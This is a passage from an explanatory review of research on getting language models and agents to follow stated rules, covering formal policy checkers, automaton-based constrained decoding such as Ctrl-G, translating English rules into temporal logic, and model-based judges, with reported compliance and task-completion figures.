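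Newer models also have trouble with temporal rules in English when they work without the help of a program. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) generated planning problems with formal constraints, translated them into English with fixed templates, and asked models for the shortest valid plan. In a block-stacking environment, o3 succeeded on 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. The generator used a conventional planner to build the problems, so that planner was guaranteed to solve the formal versions.

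In this test, the length of the task changes along with the number of rules, because Mantenoglou and colleagues chose constraints that make the shortest plan longer. In one example, three constraints lengthened it from 4 actions to 14. Some errors were unrelated to the constraints, such as trying to pick up a box without facing it.

### A program or a model as the checker

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of the rules' form from the benefit of having a checker. The agents handle customer-service requests under a written company policy, which requires, for example, that the agent identify a customer before looking up an order. The Agent-C system also expresses this policy as a formal specification. Before each tool call, a program checks whether adding the call to the record would violate the specification.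 If it would, the model has to generate a different call.

The comparison system, DynaGuard, uses a second language model to read the English policy and reject calls that it classifies as violations. The table shows the share of conversations that complied with the policy, followed by the share that both complied and completed the task.

| Model and checker | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 92% / 71% | 71% / 38% |
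| GPT-5, formal | 100% / 74% | 100% / 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93% / 77% | 70% / 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, formal | 100% / 80% | 100% / 44% |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 38% / 26% | 35% / 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, English policy | 77% / 10% | 69% / 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, formal | 100% / 53% | 100% / 36% |

Both checkers could reject Qwen's calls, but only the formal one greatly increased the number of tasks Qwen completed. Qwen completed fewer retail tasks with the English checker, probably because it rejected permitted calls. That checker has only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do much better.

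For the two leading models, enforcement improved compliance far more than task completion. On the airline tasks, Claude's compliance rose by 30 points, but its completion rate rose by less than 2. Most conversations that would have broken a rule now stayed within the rules but still did not complete the task.

### Choosing tokens with an automaton

The same method works for text if the action is choosing the next token. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes the usual approach, constrained decoding, in which an automaton determines which tokens are allowed at every step and the software masks the rest. Developers use it to make models produce valid JSON.

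Masking guarantees the form of the text but can ruin its content. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that has to end with "in the park". A masking tool let the model write about something unrelated and then attached the phrase. Masking only removes tokens that would make compliance impossible, so nothing had steered the model towards a park.

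For each possible next token, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for that token by the probability that the finished text will satisfy the rule if the model chooses it. In reinforcement-learning terms, the second probability is the value of the partial text when the only reward is 1 for compliance. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so Ctrl-G estimates it with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model trained to imitate the language model's output.

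To combine rules, Ctrl-G takes the product of their automata and calculates the probability of satisfying them all. Separate probabilities for each rule would not be enough, because a text with three words left may still have room for "in the park" or "when it rains", but not both.

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on short story passages that had to include one to three given phrases, stay within a range of word counts, or both. They applied it to TULU2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with models that had the rules in their prompts. These are the compliance rates:

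| Model | Continue a story: phrases | length | both | Fill a gap: phrases | length | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2, prompt | 35% | 33% | 1% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| GPT-4, prompt | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 20% | 27% |
| TULU2, Ctrl-G | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When TULU2 continued a story, it followed both rules only 1% of the time, though the product rule predicts 12%. GPT-4 shows no such shortfall, so the rules interfere with each other only in some models. Ctrl-G's compliance did not reduce quality. Readers who did not know the rules rated its continuations slightly higher than prompted TULU2's, though lower than GPT-4's.

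The prompted models could have done better with a simple program that checked their outputs against the rules. For each passage, every system generated 128 candidates and kept the most probable one without checking whether it complied. If 1% of a model's candidates comply, independently of each other, at least one of 128 will comply in 72% of cases (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) enforces LTL rules on an agent similarly, by asking the model again whenever its choice would break one. But sampling takes more computation as rules are added, because fewer candidates satisfy them all.

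Ctrl-G also slows down as rules are added, because its time per token grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the automaton. Not counting states that track partly written phrases, an automaton for three required phrases and a 32-word limit needs about 265 states, while one for ten phrases with the same limit needs about 34,000. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) uses nondeterministic automata, which are often much smaller. But when the required phrases can appear in any order, these automata must also distinguish every combination of phrases already written.

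Automata do not suit every rule or task. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) guarantees compliance for models that generate many tokens at once, but does not cover rules that require a context-free grammar, such as brackets nested to any depth. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) notes that strict masking can make models worse at some tasks.

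### Turning instructions into combinations of skills

A formula can also select skills instead of blocking actions. In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4 to translate instructions such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball" into Boolean expressions over nine learned value functions, one for each colour and shape. The Boolean Task Algebra then combines these functions into a policy.

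GPT-4 receives only labels such as "Symbol_0", so it has to determine which one stands for red. It proposes ten expressions, and the agent tries each one 100 times. An expression that succeeds at least 92% of the time becomes an example in later prompts. The comparison system is a single network that takes in the sentence and the image and learns every task from reward.

On 162 tasks, the agent with expressions reached 92% success, the most its learned skills allowed, after 19.6 million training steps. The network reached about 80% after 21 million. When both trained on half the tasks, the agent did about as well on the other half, while the network did clearly worse. With GPT-3.5 as the translator, the agent did no better than the network.

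This is good evidence that translating instructions into formulas can help an agent follow new ones, but we can learn little from it about long lists of rules, because no task mentions more than two properties, and both describe the same object. The held-out tasks are also not entirely new to the agent. Each pair of a colour and a shape occurs in eight tasks, such as "red and a ball" and "red but not a ball", so the random half used for training almost certainly includes every pair in some form.

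### Where translation goes wrong

Bayat and colleagues had language models translate 5,900 English descriptions of randomly generated formulas back into formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 produced an equivalent formula for 68% of them and GPT-5.5 for 63%. Opus scored 48% on requests about a robot and coloured regions, where the model must also match words to propositions. Everyday rules are seldom as convoluted as random formulas, so accuracy on them is probably higher.

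The size of the formula's automaton was the strongest predictor of failure. The length of the English sentence mattered little after controlling for the formula's complexity.

Some errors come from misreading a single word. In an example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a model treated "unless" as a plain negation, although it meant "until a condition occurs". In other cases, models omit half of a conjunction. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) includes a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen. Models often formalised only the part about the speaker or only the part about the listeners.

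The chance of a translation error can therefore grow with the number of rules, k. At 95% accuracy per rule, the product rule gives a 60% chance of translating all ten correctly. Yang and colleagues translate each rule separately and join the formulas with ∧, so errors accumulate, but a longer list doesn't make any single rule harder to translate. Translating the whole list at once would probably be less accurate, since every "eventually" rule enlarges the automaton. Neither study measured how translation accuracy changes with the number of rules.

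A translation error happens once, before the agent acts, so a person can find and correct it. If nobody does, the agent will enforce the wrong rule every time. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the whole retail policy, and an agent using the translation did exactly as well as one using the handwritten specification. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one policy.

### Rules that need a judge

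Even a correct formula can't be applied unless something can detect whether its propositions are true. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) give the example of a customer-service agent that must warmly greet the customer and state its identification number before discussing anything else. Logic can express the order of these events, but something still has to judge whether the greeting was warm.

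One method uses a language model to label the events and a program to check their order. It detected violations of rules about events over time better than language models that judged the whole record themselves. Even with small labelling models, it matched or outperformed leading models used as judges.

Even with only one rule, the detector is more likely to make an error in a longer conversation. Suppose "be polite" becomes G *polite*, and a model checks every sentence. If it wrongly calls 1% of polite sentences rude, a perfectly polite answer of 50 sentences has a 39% chance of failing (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Writing the rule as a formula adds almost nothing here, because the difficult part is deciding what counts as polite.
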